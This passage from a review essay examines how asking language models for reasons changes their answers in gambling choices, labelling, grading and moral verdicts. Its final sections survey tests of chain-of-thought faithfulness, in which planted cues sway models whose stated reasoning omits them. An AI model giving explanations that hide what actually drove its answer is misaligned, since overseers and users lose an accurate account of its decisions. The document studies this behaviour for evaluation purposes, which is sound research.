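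Support for this comes from open models that have both a conversational and a reasoning version. Ge and colleagues fitted a formula to each model's choices in which the probability of picking gamble A is 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)), where Δ is how much more the model values A than B. A higher β means the model more reliably picks the gamble it values more. If Δ is 0.1, a β of 8 gives a 69% chance of picking A, and a β of 48 gives 99%. They capped β at 1,000.

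| Conversational and reasoning version | β, stated odds | β, histories |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 8 and 1,000 | 19 and 7 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct and Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 48 and 1,000 | 17 and 913 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct and Olmo-3-7B-Think | 220 and 1,000 | 4.8 and 702 |

When the odds are stated, all three reasoning versions are far more decisive than their counterparts. When the models see histories of outcomes instead, the reasoning version of Qwen2.5 is less decisive than its counterpart, although Ge and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from individual parameters. The comparison supports a link between training in mathematical reasoning and choosing like a maximiser, but it provides little evidence about whether longer explanations harm models without that training.

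The Olmo pair also complicates the idea that conversational models lack reasoning training. Olmo-3-7B-Instruct started from a version of Olmo-3-7B-Think that had already gone through the first stage of reasoning training, so it had been trained on plenty of worked reasoning before its developers made it a conversational model. Perhaps it instead lacks the habit of reasoning before it answers.

Results from other models are also evidence against a lack of mathematical skill as the explanation. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) examined 13,538 replies in which a model did not choose the option with the higher expected value. All but three of the models stated an expected value in at least 93% of these replies, and the stated value was rarely wrong. The exceptions were GPT-5.6 (62%), GPT-4o (52%) and Llama 3.3 (31%). Older models calculated the expected value but then gave more weight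 to the details of the scenario, while newer models more often acted on the expected value. If the conversational models in the gambling experiment behaved like those older models, they could have calculated the expected value correctly and still chosen the certain 3,500.

Questions that give payoff histories are harder than those that state the odds, and they make up 96 of the 108 questions under each instruction. A model can justify a choice in one sentence by writing that one gamble pays more on average. To justify it mathematically, the model may try to count the payoffs in two lists of 100 numbers, and a conversational model could easily miscount. If miscounting is the cause, asking for a mathematical explanation should make choices worse on the histories but have little or no harmful effect when the odds are stated. Ge and colleagues have the data to check this, but they don't report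 the explanation results separately for the two kinds of question.

Asking for a single sentence of explanation may help simply by weakening a bias towards the first gamble. The order of the gambles strongly influenced the conversational models, and a model that must reply with only a letter may lean towards the first. If giving a reason reduces that bias, the model's choices would correlate more strongly with the maximiser's even if it were no better at judging what the gambles are worth. Comparing the two orders under each instruction would test this.

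The small change in several reasoning models is easier to explain, because they write a calculation whether or not anyone asks for one. Asking them for mathematics only adds a second calculation after the one that shaped the answer. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) prints an example in which Qwen3-8B had to choose between $100 today and $105 tomorrow, answering only with A, B or "Indifferent". Its chain of thought discusses what the $100 could earn overnight, and equates a daily interest rate of 0.05% with 6% a year. The correct figure is about 18% without compounding, but the extra $5 is worth a day's wait at either rate.

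Long reasoning can help when a model has to combine evidence for itself. *Active probabilistic reasoning in humans and LLMs* finds that extended reasoning greatly improves how models draw conclusions from evidence but only modestly improves how they gather it. The payoff histories required only drawing conclusions, because the model received all the evidence at once. The finding therefore fits the hosted reasoning models' good results on histories, but a brief explanation written on request differs from trained reasoning.

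### Choice first or explanation first

The two instructions that ask for an explanation mention the choice first, but neither requires that order. The order matters for the wordiness account because an explanation written after the letter can't change the choice. If the models gave the letter first, any difference in choices between the instructions must come from the instructions themselves.

In the housing survey by Cai and colleagues, Qwen and Gemma changed their answers mainly when the reasons came first. If the models choosing between gambles behave the same way, the effect of the short explanation may come mostly from replies that began with it. This is only a guess, because the models and questions are so different.

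The instruction may also have affected whether the model gave its choice before or after the explanation. A model asked for one sentence might write "A, because it pays more on average," while a model asked for mathematics may be more likely to work through the calculation and end with a letter. The comparison between short and mathematical explanations would then partly be a comparison between answering first and explaining first. Sorting the replies by whether the letter or the explanation came first would show how often this happened.

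It is also unclear how much the two explanations differ in length. Ge and colleagues describe the mathematical condition as a full reasoning trace and a longer rationale, but they prompt the model for something "brief". Testing one sentence of arithmetic and a long paragraph without numbers would have helped separate the effect of length from the effect of using mathematics.

Replies also had a limit of 1,024 tokens, and the choice rates exclude replies without a valid choice. A model that started adding up a long history could have reached the limit before naming a gamble. If asking for a mathematical explanation caused more of these failures, the remaining replies would over-represent easier questions and shorter calculations.

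Ge and colleagues tested changes of wording only in the line that introduces the gambles. With openings such as "Here are..." and "Please consider...", correlations averaged 0.91 between reasoning models and 0.31 between reasoning and conversational models, so the two kinds of model still differed. It is still unknown whether the effect of "one brief sentence" would persist if the request for it were worded differently.

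### Three pairs are very few

The expected values in the first pair differ by only 0.36, or about 1%, but with stated odds this pair counts as much as the second, where the difference is 500. Suppose a model always takes the gamble with the higher expected value in the other two pairs. Its correlation on the stated-odds questions is 1 if it does the same in the first pair, about 0.82 if it picks at random there, and 0.33 if it always takes the gamble with the lower expected value. A request that changed only how the model chooses in the first pair would therefore appear to make it much more or less rational.

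This problem is less serious in the histories. The averages in the first pair typically differ by about 12 with 20 random payoffs from each gamble, and by about 5 with 100. The gamble with the lower expected value has the higher average almost half the time. The benchmark presumably uses the averages of the listed payoffs, since a model could hardly get a correlation near 1 with a benchmark based on odds the model never saw. If so, the first pair is rarely a near-tie in the histories.

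All the histories still come from the same three pairs of gambles. Running them ten times, in two orders and on 20 models, shows more about how models treat these gambles, but not how they would treat others. The slides by Ge and colleagues list more gambles and the effect of explanation mode as future work.

Each gamble also involves only gains or only losses, which rules out some conclusions about losses. The fitted formula includes a parameter for loss aversion, a tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) explains that a choice can measure loss aversion only when it sets a possible gain against a possible loss. GPT-5.1's fitted value is 1,000, the highest the fit allowed, even though the model chose almost exactly like a maximiser. This value isn't evidence of extreme loss aversion because, as Ge and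 colleagues acknowledge, their data can't separate the parameter from decisiveness on losses.

### Expected value is one standard among several

In the experiment, a model counts as more rational the closer its choices are to those of an expected-value maximiser. But the models' prompts didn't include an instruction to maximise anything, and the human participants were told to choose the option they preferred. Someone who avoids risk by taking a certain 3,500 over an 80% chance of 5,000 isn't making an error if they need the 3,500 to pay a debt.

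A perfectly consistent chooser can have a very low correlation with the maximiser. For example, a chooser might value each payoff at its square root, a common way to represent the second thousand mattering less than the first. As gains, the gambles in the second pair are then worth 0.8 × √5,000 ≈ 56.6 and √3,500 ≈ 59.2, so it takes the certain payoff. It also takes gamble B in the other two pairs. If it treats losses as the mirror image of gains, it takes gamble A in all three pairs when the payoffs are losses. Its correlation with the maximiser is then −0.33. A model that moved towards this pattern after a request for mathematics would appear to have become less rational.

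The measure of consistency between gains and losses has the same standard built in, since it counts choosers as consistent if they reverse their choice when gains become losses. Someone who avoids risk in both cases will choose the certain gain of 3,500 and the certain loss of 3,500, and so counts as completely inconsistent on that pair.

By contrast, *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) treats a safe choice as a preference and makes no claim about which choice is better. In its scenarios, a safe option keeps 200 of 600 units and a risky one keeps all or nothing. In some of them, the risky option also keeps 200 on average. In others, the chance of success is given only as a range from 10% to 50%, so the average could be anywhere between 60 and 300.

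A model asked for a mathematical explanation still has to choose which quantity to calculate, and two correct calculations can favor opposite choices. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* describes GPT-5.6 assessing a fund with equal chances of returning 12% or 2% a year. Instead of using the 7% average, the model compounded both returns over ten years and found that each dollar would grow to an average of about $2.16. In a fund that pays 7% a year for certain, each dollar would grow to $1.97. The uncertain fund gives higher average wealth, but the certain one gives a slightly higher average logarithm of wealth, another measure that some models used in that benchmark.

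Sometimes the calculation doesn't determine the choice. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) prints a model's evaluation of a certain gain of 0.5, a 50% chance of 1 and a 25% chance of 2. Assuming a risk-neutral chooser, the model correctly calculates that all three are worth 0.5. It still has to pick one, so its choice must depend on something outside the calculation.

### Other prompts and newer models

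Studies of how language models handle money and risk differ in whether they ask for reasons. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) tells the model not to explain its choice between two gambles. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) asks for a choice, a confidence level and an explanation of fewer than 50 words, in that order. If one sentence of explanation can change a model's choices, two such studies could reach different conclusions about the same model's willingness to take risks just because their instructions differ. Readers should therefore check the prompts before comparing the results.

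*Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) asked GPT-4 to think step by step and explain its choice between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, then used a second query to ask for the number of the option it had chosen. The recorded choice therefore always came after the reasoning, which avoids some of the uncertainty about order, and a program didn't have to search a long reply to find it.

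No one seems to have replicated the explanation result, and newer models may behave differently. The newer models in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* follow expected value more closely and more often ignore details that don't affect it, so asking for an explanation has less room to improve their choices. Wording still affects them. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) found that describing options as losses instead of gains shifted the advice of all seven models it tested. The average shift was 0.363 with both the original wording and conversational paraphrases.

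A better test of short and mathematical explanations could use nine prompts. One would be a direct prompt, and the other eight would ask for a short verbal, long verbal, short mathematical or long mathematical explanation, either before or after the choice. Testing 100 new pairs of gambles in both orders, and running everything twice to measure the noise, would take 3,600 replies per model, slightly more than the 3,240 the original experiment used on three pairs.

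## When giving reasons improves an answer and when it makes it worse

In the gambling experiment, asking for one sentence and asking for mathematics often shifted a model's answers in opposite directions, and neither direction was clearly right. Other tasks have an agreed right answer, or at least a human answer to compare with. On these tasks, writing the reasons first helps a conversational model a great deal with arithmetic and logic, does little for many everyday questions, and can worsen the scores and labels the model assigns.

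### People who explain their choices

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking Too Much*, had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that experts for the magazine *Consumer Reports* had already ranked. Some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it, while the others filled in an unrelated questionnaire. The ratings of students who gave no reasons had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.11 for students who gave reasons.

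In a second experiment, students who analysed their reasons for preferring certain psychology courses were less likely to choose the ones that former students had rated highly. Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that people don't fully know why they like something. They write down whatever is plausible and easy to put into words, then adjust their preference to match. (Experts are a debatable standard for taste, of course. A student may simply like the 44th-best jam.)

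Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants in total, that compared people who talked while doing a task with people who did it silently. Saying aloud whatever came to mind made no measurable difference to performance (a correlation of −0.03). People who had to describe or explain what they were doing performed better than the silent group. Both kinds of talking tended to slow people down.

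These results are compatible because most of the tasks that Fox and colleagues reviewed had an objective score. Looking for a justification can expose a mistake in a puzzle solution, but not in a preference for one jam over another, because there is no correct preference.

Asking a model for reasons is more like telling a person to explain their thinking than telling them to think aloud. But a person working silently can still go through twenty steps, whereas a conversational model that must reply with one word has nowhere to write an intermediate result. Writing anything useful before the answer gives the model more computation, so even plain thinking aloud could help it when it wouldn't help a person.

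### What "better" can mean

Asking a model for reasons can change four things about its answers, which don't necessarily change together. Accuracy is how often the answer is right. Consistency is how often the model repeats its answer when someone asks again or changes something irrelevant, such as the order of the options. Confidence is how strongly the model favours one answer within a single run. Similarity to people is how closely its answers match human ones, which may be the only standard when nobody can say which answer is right.

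A model that refuses every refund is perfectly consistent and may be confident, but it is wrong about every customer who deserves one. The shop has to decide which of the four qualities it needs before it can judge whether asking for reasons helps.

### Arithmetic, logic and everyday questions

Early results were mixed. Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, tested prompts whose worked examples gave an explanation before the answer, after it or not at all. When judging whether one sentence follows from another, InstructGPT, an early model trained to follow instructions, scored 56.8% without explanations, 41.8% when it explained first and 59.4% when it explained after answering. On a made-up puzzle about who knows whom, explaining first raised its score from 54.8% to 58.5%. A newer model, text-davinci-002, gained between 4.7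 and 14.9 percentage points from explaining first on all three tasks.

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, examined results from more than 100 papers and found that chain of thought helped mainly with mathematics, logic and symbol manipulation. It raised average performance on those tasks from 45.5% to 56.9%, but only from 56.1% to 56.8% on all others.

*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent comparison, although its four conversational models are now fairly old. The figures here are averages over the four models, with no worked examples in the prompt.

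| Task | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems | 24.6% | 80.9% | +56.3 points |
| True-or-false logical expressions | 51.6% | 80.6% | +29.0 |
| Picking the sarcastic sentence of two | 56.6% | 75.2% | +18.6 |
| Predicting how a typical person would judge a cause | 58.7% | 64.8% | +6.1 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 59.3% | 59.1% | −0.2 |
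| Commonsense questions | 76.0% | 75.6% | −0.4 |

The top two rows and the bottom two fit the pattern that Sprague and colleagues found. Sarcasm doesn't, since it involves neither mathematics nor formal logic. Direct answers on the sarcasm task were barely better than a coin toss, and six worked examples without explanations hardly helped (58.7%). When the examples included explanations by o3-mini, a reasoning model, accuracy rose to 81.4%. So "mathematics and logic" is a good first guess about where reasons help, but they also help on some other tasks.

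Much of the gain in mathematics may have come from how the models responded to the bare prompt, since six examples with answers but no reasons raised accuracy from 24.6% to 72.4%. Adding reasons to examples can also lower accuracy. On the commonsense questions, accuracy fell from 79.1% to 75.3% when the examples included explanations written by the tested model itself.

Some tasks get harder when people try to put their thinking into words. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, tested whether the same is true of models. In one task, the model sees strings of letters produced by hidden rules and judges whether new strings follow the same rules. People often learn such rules intuitively and do worse when they try to state them. On this task, o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored 36.3 percentage points lower than GPT-4o answering directly. The two models differ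 in other ways, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap, but chain of thought also lowered conversational models' scores on the task.

Liu and colleagues found similar harm when models recognised faces or learned labels that have exceptions. On three other tasks where deliberation hurts people, it didn't reliably hurt the models. One of these was choosing between apartments based on long lists of features. This strains a person's memory, but a model can look back at the list. So when deliberation hurts people on a task, it may also hurt a model, but we still need to check whether the reason people struggle applies to the model.

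### Finding evidence in documents

Many organisations want a label for a document and the passages that support that label. Elbakian and Carton (2025), in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, tested GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 300 items from each of five collections. The explanations were quotations from the document, and every prompt in the table included four or six worked examples.

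| Collection | GPT-4: direct, answer-first, reason-first | Gemini: direct, answer-first, reason-first |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 89.3%, 89.7%, 86.1% | 89.2%, 88.5%, 87.4% |
| Scientific claims | 84.3%, 87.0%, 83.3% | 82.0%, 83.7%, 84.1% |
| Personal attacks in comments | 77.7%, 79.0%, 74.3% | 70.3%, 72.8%, 69.0% |
| Comparisons of medical treatments | 80.9%, 87.0%, 88.8% | 76.7%, 83.9%, 83.1% |
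| Health claims | 73.3%, 83.5%, 78.3% | 78.7%, 80.9%, 81.9% |

Asking for quotations helped most on the two medical collections, which have the longest documents. Elsewhere the effect was small and sometimes negative. GPT-4 did better on four of the five collections when it gave its answer first, and the difference between the two orders was significant on reading comprehension, scientific claims and health claims. The order made no significant difference for Gemini. The claim in the paper's introduction that order doesn't matter is true only of Gemini.

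The worked examples are a likely reason that answer-first prompts improved accuracy, since the model's own quotations come too late to affect the label. In the direct prompt, each example showed a document and its label, but in the other two formats it also showed which passages supported the label. The model could use this to work out what to look for. If so, adding "quote your evidence" to a prompt without examples may bring little of the benefit.

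The reason-first figure for medical treatments is also less solid than it looks. GPT-4 failed to produce a single valid quotation for 40.3% of the 300 documents, and its score of 88.8% (159 right out of 179) leaves those documents out. A direct answer needs no quotation, so it can't fail in this way. If the missing documents were the hard ones, the reported gain of 7.9 points is too high. Gemini's gain of 3.2 points on the health claims is smaller but easier to trust, because only one document in 300 dropped out.

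Even when quotations don't improve the label, they may help a reviewer find mistakes. On the personal attacks, GPT-4's quotations matched people's far better when its label was right (0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1) than when it was wrong (0.15). Some of this gap arises because people marked passages only in comments they considered attacks, so when GPT-4 wrongly called a comment an attack, anything it quoted counted as a mismatch.

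### Labelling short texts

Social scientists use language models to label large numbers of posts, reviews and headlines, and asking for an explanation can move those labels further from the ones people give. In *Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways* (2024), Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues varied the prompts for three models from mid-2023. When they asked ChatGPT to explain its labels for film reviews, the share it labeled neutral rose from 19.7% to 54.4%. Human raters had labeled 17.6% of the reviews neutral.

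| Task | ChatGPT's accuracy without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 46.1% | 36.2% |
| Framing of news headlines | 67.0% | 54.9% |
| Stance towards a rumour | 59.6% | 63.7% |
| Toxicity of comments | 71.3% | 71.2% |

PaLM 2, a Google model, by contrast gained 5.4 points on sentiment when asked to explain its answers. Asking for explanations also made some models better at following instructions. PaLM 2 produced a usable sentiment label 91.7% of the time with an explanation and 77.9% without. This complicates the accuracy comparison, because Atreja and colleagues calculated accuracy only on the usable replies.

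It is not known why ChatGPT shifted toward "neutral". A neutral label may be easier to justify in a sentence, like the refusal in the refund example. The models are too old for these percentages to predict how current models behave, but the test is still useful. Counting the labels with and without the request for an explanation shows whether one has become more common, and this doesn't require knowing the right answers.

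### Judging the work of other models

Developers often use one language model to grade another's replies, and this is the most heavily studied kind of automated grading. Asking the grading model to give reasons can make its grades more consistent but less accurate.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had 13 models compare pairs of answers to 650 questions. Each model saw every pair twice, in opposite orders, and was counted as inconsistent on a pair if its preference changed. With the standard prompt, which asked for an explanation before the verdict, Gemini 2.5 Pro was inconsistent on 7.2% of easy pairs and 25.0% of hard ones. Human graders were inconsistent on 14.5% and 33.2%, but different people saw the two orders, so these figures include disagreement between people.

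Removing the explanation made most judges less consistent. On the hard pairs, Qwen3-30B became 52% less stable, while a few strong models, such as DeepSeek-V3, held steady or improved. Raising the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b, which has three settings, made its verdicts more consistent, though Feng and colleagues describe the benefit of deeper reasoning as minor. Having the judge write its criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair reduced inconsistency by 16.1%. A shop could likewise set its criteria for late returns before looking at any customer's case.

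However, a judge can be consistent without being accurate. One that declared every pair a tie would get a perfect score on this test. Feng and colleagues show that the more consistent of their 13 models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of about 0.88. But this comparison between models doesn't show that a given model becomes more accurate when an explanation makes it more consistent.

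Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, did measure accuracy, and their results are less favourable to explanations. They had language models score replies from 1 to 9 and recorded the probability of each score. When GPT-4o gave a brief explanation first, its probabilities were concentrated in a narrower range of scores. On one benchmark, the standard deviation fell from 0.103 to 0.039 after the scores were rescaled to 0–1.

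Asking a model judge to explain its score can lose useful information by concentrating the probability on one score. Suppose a judge's most likely score is 7 for both replies, but it gives one of them a fair chance of an 8. That reply then has the higher average score. If the explanation pushes nearly all the probability onto 7 for both, they tie. When Wang and colleagues used the average score, judges did better without an explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons. Llama 3.1 8B, scoring one reply at a time, was 79.3% accurate without an explanation and 72.7% accurate with one. For GPT-4o the difference was only 0.6 points, and using its single most likely score instead of the average, it did slightly better with an explanation (85.1% against 84.0%).

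The advice changes again when the judge only has to pick the better of two replies. Explaining their choice made small models much more accurate at this task. Prometheus-2-7B, a model trained for grading, got 75.4% right on one benchmark with an explanation and 33.4% without, which is worse than guessing.

The narrower spread doesn't mean that a second run would agree with the first. Let Y be the score, x the prompt and t the explanation. The variance of the score over many runs is

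Var(Y | x) = E[Var(Y | x, t)] + Var(E[Y | x, t])

The first term is the spread in scores that remains once the model has written an explanation, and the second is the spread between explanations. Wang and colleagues generated one explanation for each case by greedy decoding, so they measured only the spread that remained after that explanation. If half of all possible explanations led firmly to a score of 4 and half to a score of 8, each run would look certain, and only repeated runs would reveal that the scores had a standard deviation of 2 points.

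### Putting numbers on probability words

In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of eleven expressions, such as "unlikely" or "almost certain". They asked for the number alone in one prompt, and for the number and a short paragraph of reasons in another. Each model answered each prompt ten times.

Most models gave steadier numbers when they also gave reasons, but the numbers differed more between models. Giving reasons would therefore have helped someone who used one model throughout, but it would have made the numbers shift more if they switched to another.

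Asking for reasons didn't make the models more like people. Their numbers were higher than the human averages for most expressions under both prompts, and some small models moved further from people on "possible" and "probable" when asked for reasons. The models also inflated negative expressions such as "improbable" more than positive ones, but this gap narrowed in 13 of the 19 models when they were asked for reasons.

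"Possible" is a special case because people disagree about what it means, with some putting it near 0 and others near 50. Several strong models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, gave it a steady number when asked for the number alone but varying numbers when asked for reasons. Petridis and colleagues suggest that asking for reasons brought out the word's different meanings. That could be right, though they didn't test whether the numbers fell into two groups. Even if the numbers did, a reader can do little with a number that changes from run to run. It would be better for the reply to say that the word has two common meanings.

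In other cases the model lost track of the task. GPT-5.4-nano sometimes answered 50 when asked about "impossible", and at least once answered 90. gpt-oss-20b once answered 1 when asked about "almost certain", because it was estimating how likely anyone was to type the text of the prompt. Readers couldn't tell what had gone wrong from the number alone, so the reasons are worth keeping even when asking for them may have caused the mistake.

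Petridis and colleagues describe the explanation as coming before the answer, but their prompt asks for a "number" field and then a "reason" field. In a conversational model, the prompt's wording must therefore have made the number more consistent. Besides requesting a reason, the prompt told the model to state the probability as the chance that the event does happen, which may have cleared up confusion about the scale. Testing a prompt with the probability instruction but no request for a reason would separate the effects of the two.

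### Moral verdicts with thinking switched on and off

Most of the evidence so far comes from conversational models. Some newer models let the user switch extended reasoning on or off, so researchers can compare the two modes within the same model. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, tested five models on 100 moral scenarios, three times in each mode. The prompt always asked for a verdict and then for reasons in the same reply, so the comparison shows the effect of extended reasoning, not the effect of asking for an explanation.

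| Model | Average length of thinking, in tokens | Verdict changed | Ethical label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

The ethical label is the model's own name for its approach, such as "utilitarian". Madur concludes that thinking changes the label more often than the verdict. It may, but labels also varied more when the same model was run three times under identical conditions, on 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios compared with 0 to 7 for verdicts. The table compares majority votes, which are steadier than single runs, but much of the last column could still be noise, as could the 1% for Claude and Gemini.

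The models' "thinking" settings also differed widely. Qwen wrote about 80 times as much thinking as Claude, and Gemini's "off" setting still allowed a minimal amount. Claude's 1% figure may only show that 33 tokens of thinking have little effect.

Thinking had a mixed effect on agreement between the five models. With thinking off, they disagreed on 21 of the 100 scenarios. On those 21, the average number of agreeing pairs of models rose from 5.4 to 6.7, out of a possible ten, with thinking on. But on four of the 79 scenarios where all five had agreed, one model now gave a different answer. The net gain was about 11 agreeing pairs in 1,000. Madur chose the 21 scenarios because the models disagreed on them in that set of runs, so some would probably have shown less disagreement on a rerun even without thinking.

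The most encouraging result came from a fairness test with ten scenarios, each in three versions that differed only in details such as a person's race or age. Thinking reduced the number of scenarios with inconsistent verdicts from three to one for DeepSeek, and from two to one for GPT-5.5 and Qwen. In another test, which presented each scenario in two wordings, thinking reduced the number of pairs with consistent verdicts from all ten to nine for both Claude and DeepSeek. These changes are too small to justify a policy, although Madur recommends thinking as a sensible default where fairness matters.

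These results don't measure accuracy, because Madur's scenarios have no official right answers. It is also unclear how much a visible explanation adds after a reasoning model has finished its reasoning steps.

### What to expect from each kind of task

The guide below applies to conversational models unless otherwise noted. "Strong" means several studies agree and the effect is large. "Moderate" means the effect appears in several models but depends on the set-up or on old models. "Weak" means the evidence is a single small or poorly separated comparison.

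| Task | Likely effect of asking for reasons | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and formal logic | Reason-first raises accuracy, often by a lot | Strong |
| Commonsense questions | Little change in accuracy | Moderate |
| Patterns that are hard to put into words | Reason-first can lower accuracy, including in reasoning models | Moderate |
| Labelling long documents | Asking for quotations can raise accuracy, and answer-first may do as well as reason-first | Moderate |
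| Labelling the tone or framing of short texts | Accuracy can go either way, and one label may become much more common | Moderate, from old models |
| Scoring replies on a scale | Higher confidence, but often lower accuracy if the average score is used | Moderate |
| Choosing the better of two replies | Usually better consistency, and better accuracy for small models | Moderate |
| Turning vague words into numbers | Steadier within a model, less agreement between models, no closer to people | Weak, because the prompts differed in other ways |
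| Choosing between gambles | Depends on the kind of explanation requested | Weak |
| Moral verdicts, with thinking switched on | Few verdicts change, with possible small gains in fairness | Weak |

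## How to test whether an explanation names what caused the answer

An explanation can change an answer and still misreport what caused it. For example, the spelling mistakes in a customer's refund request might lead the model to write only about the missed deadline, and writing about the deadline might then lead it to refuse the refund.

To test whether an explanation names what caused the answer, a tester has to change something and see whether the answer and the explanation change together. The four main ways to do this without looking inside the model are to plant a cue in the prompt, edit the model's stated reasons, ask the model what would have changed its answer, and check whether the explanation helps a reader predict the model's other answers.

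### People misreport their reasons too

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes the same problem in people. In one study, shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

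Nisbett and Wilson also found that people who only heard a situation described often guessed the same reasons that the participants gave. They concluded that people often infer a plausible cause for their behaviour instead of observing the real one. Sometimes the inferred cause is right, so even a correct report doesn't show that the person observed the cause.

In choice-blindness experiments, people defend a choice they never made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph, or sometimes secretly the other one, and asked for reasons for the choice. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they often explained the choice as if it had been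 theirs, and some mentioned features that only the wrong face had.

In both experiments, the researchers could tell that the reasons were wrong because they had arranged the situation themselves. Testers can do this more easily with a language model because they can change one detail and ask the question again in a new conversation, whereas a shopper would remember the first time.

### Planting a cue

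Turpin and three colleagues introduced the planted-cue test for chains of thought in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. For one cue, they reordered the options in the worked examples so that the right answer was always "A". Such cues lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by as much as 36 percentage points, but the models' reasoning almost never mentioned the cues.

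Zaman and Srivastava (2025) describe a test in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* The model first answers a multiple-choice question. The tester then picks one of the other options at random, adds a hint towards it and asks the question again. If the model switches to the hinted option, the tester checks whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava used three kinds of hint: a sentence giving a Stanford professor's opinion, an answer hidden in the prompt's metadata, and black squares next to the suggested option. In three small conversational models, the reasoning left out the hint for at least 80% of the switched answers, and for nearly all of them when the hint was the squares or the metadata.

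Reasoning models mention hints more often than conversational models do. *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reported that when a hint changed the model's answer, DeepSeek-R1 described the hint's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a related conversational model. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) reported only 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The two studies used different questions, hints and ways of judging a mention, so neither percentage is a general rate for the model.

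The result of a test can also depend on whether the tester reads the model's thinking text or only its visible answer. In *Lie to Me* (2026), keywords about the hint appeared in about 87.5% of reasoning models' thinking text but in only 28.6% of their visible answers. A keyword search also counts cases where a model mentions the hint to dismiss it. An organization that saves only the visible explanation could therefore lose a mention of the real cause that appeared in the thinking text.

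The test still requires judging whether a text mentions the hint, and Zaman and Srivastava's automated judge did this badly. It agreed with their own labels 80% of the time, but only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. If these figures come from the same sample, about 16% of the texts mentioned the hint, so a judge that never reported a mention would have agreed with the labels 84% of the time. The false mentions and the missed ones nearly cancel out, so the judge's estimate of how often texts mention the hint may be about right, even though its labels for individual texts are unreliable. Zaman and Srivastava's comparisons with other tests also held up when they kept only texts that contained none of the hint's words.

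### A planted cue with counts

Suppose the shop takes 200 past requests that its model approved. It adds the line "A colleague thinks this should be refused" to each prompt, runs them again and gets these invented results:

| Verdict with the line added | Explanation mentions the colleague | No mention | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed to REFUSE | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Still APPROVE | 35 | 105 | 140 |

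The usual score uses only the first row, where 15 of 60 explanations (25%) mention the colleague. But some of those verdicts might have changed even without the line. If the shop reruns the original prompts and 10 of the 200 come out as refusals, the line caused only about 50 of the 60 changes. Explanations for the other 10 shouldn't mention the colleague, so at best 15 of 50 explanations (30%) mention the cause.

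In the second row, where the verdict stayed the same, the explanation mentioned the colleague in 35 of 140 cases, also 25%. So the shop can't use a mention to judge whether the line changed the verdict. If the counts had been 45 of 60 and 7 of 140, the verdict would have changed in 45 of the 52 cases with a mention, and a mention would be a useful warning.

Testers also have to distinguish between mentioning a factor and admitting that it influenced the answer. The explanation "A colleague suggests refusing, but the policy decides the matter" mentions the colleague's suggestion but denies that it had any effect. If the suggestion did change the answer, this explanation is worse than one that leaves the colleague out.

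The line may also have had an effect where the verdict stayed the same. It might have lowered the chance of approval from 95% to 60% for a request that still came out as APPROVE. Only repeated runs would show this. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues against treating a single run as definitive evidence of faithfulness, because both the answer and the explanation can change from one run to the next.

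The test's biggest weakness is that it only covers cues the tester thinks of. A model's explanations may always mention the influence of a colleague's opinion and still omit the influence of spelling. Another problem, raised in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), is that newer models follow planted hints less often, which leaves testers with fewer switched answers to examine.

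### Judges that fit their reasons to a label

Language models that grade other models' work can also change the reasons they give to fit a cue. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, asked five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters which of two summaries was better, and why. In most of the experiments, the same language model had paraphrased both summaries, so there was no good reason to prefer either. The researchers labeled one as coming from a language model and the other as coming from an older program that builds summaries out of copied sentences.

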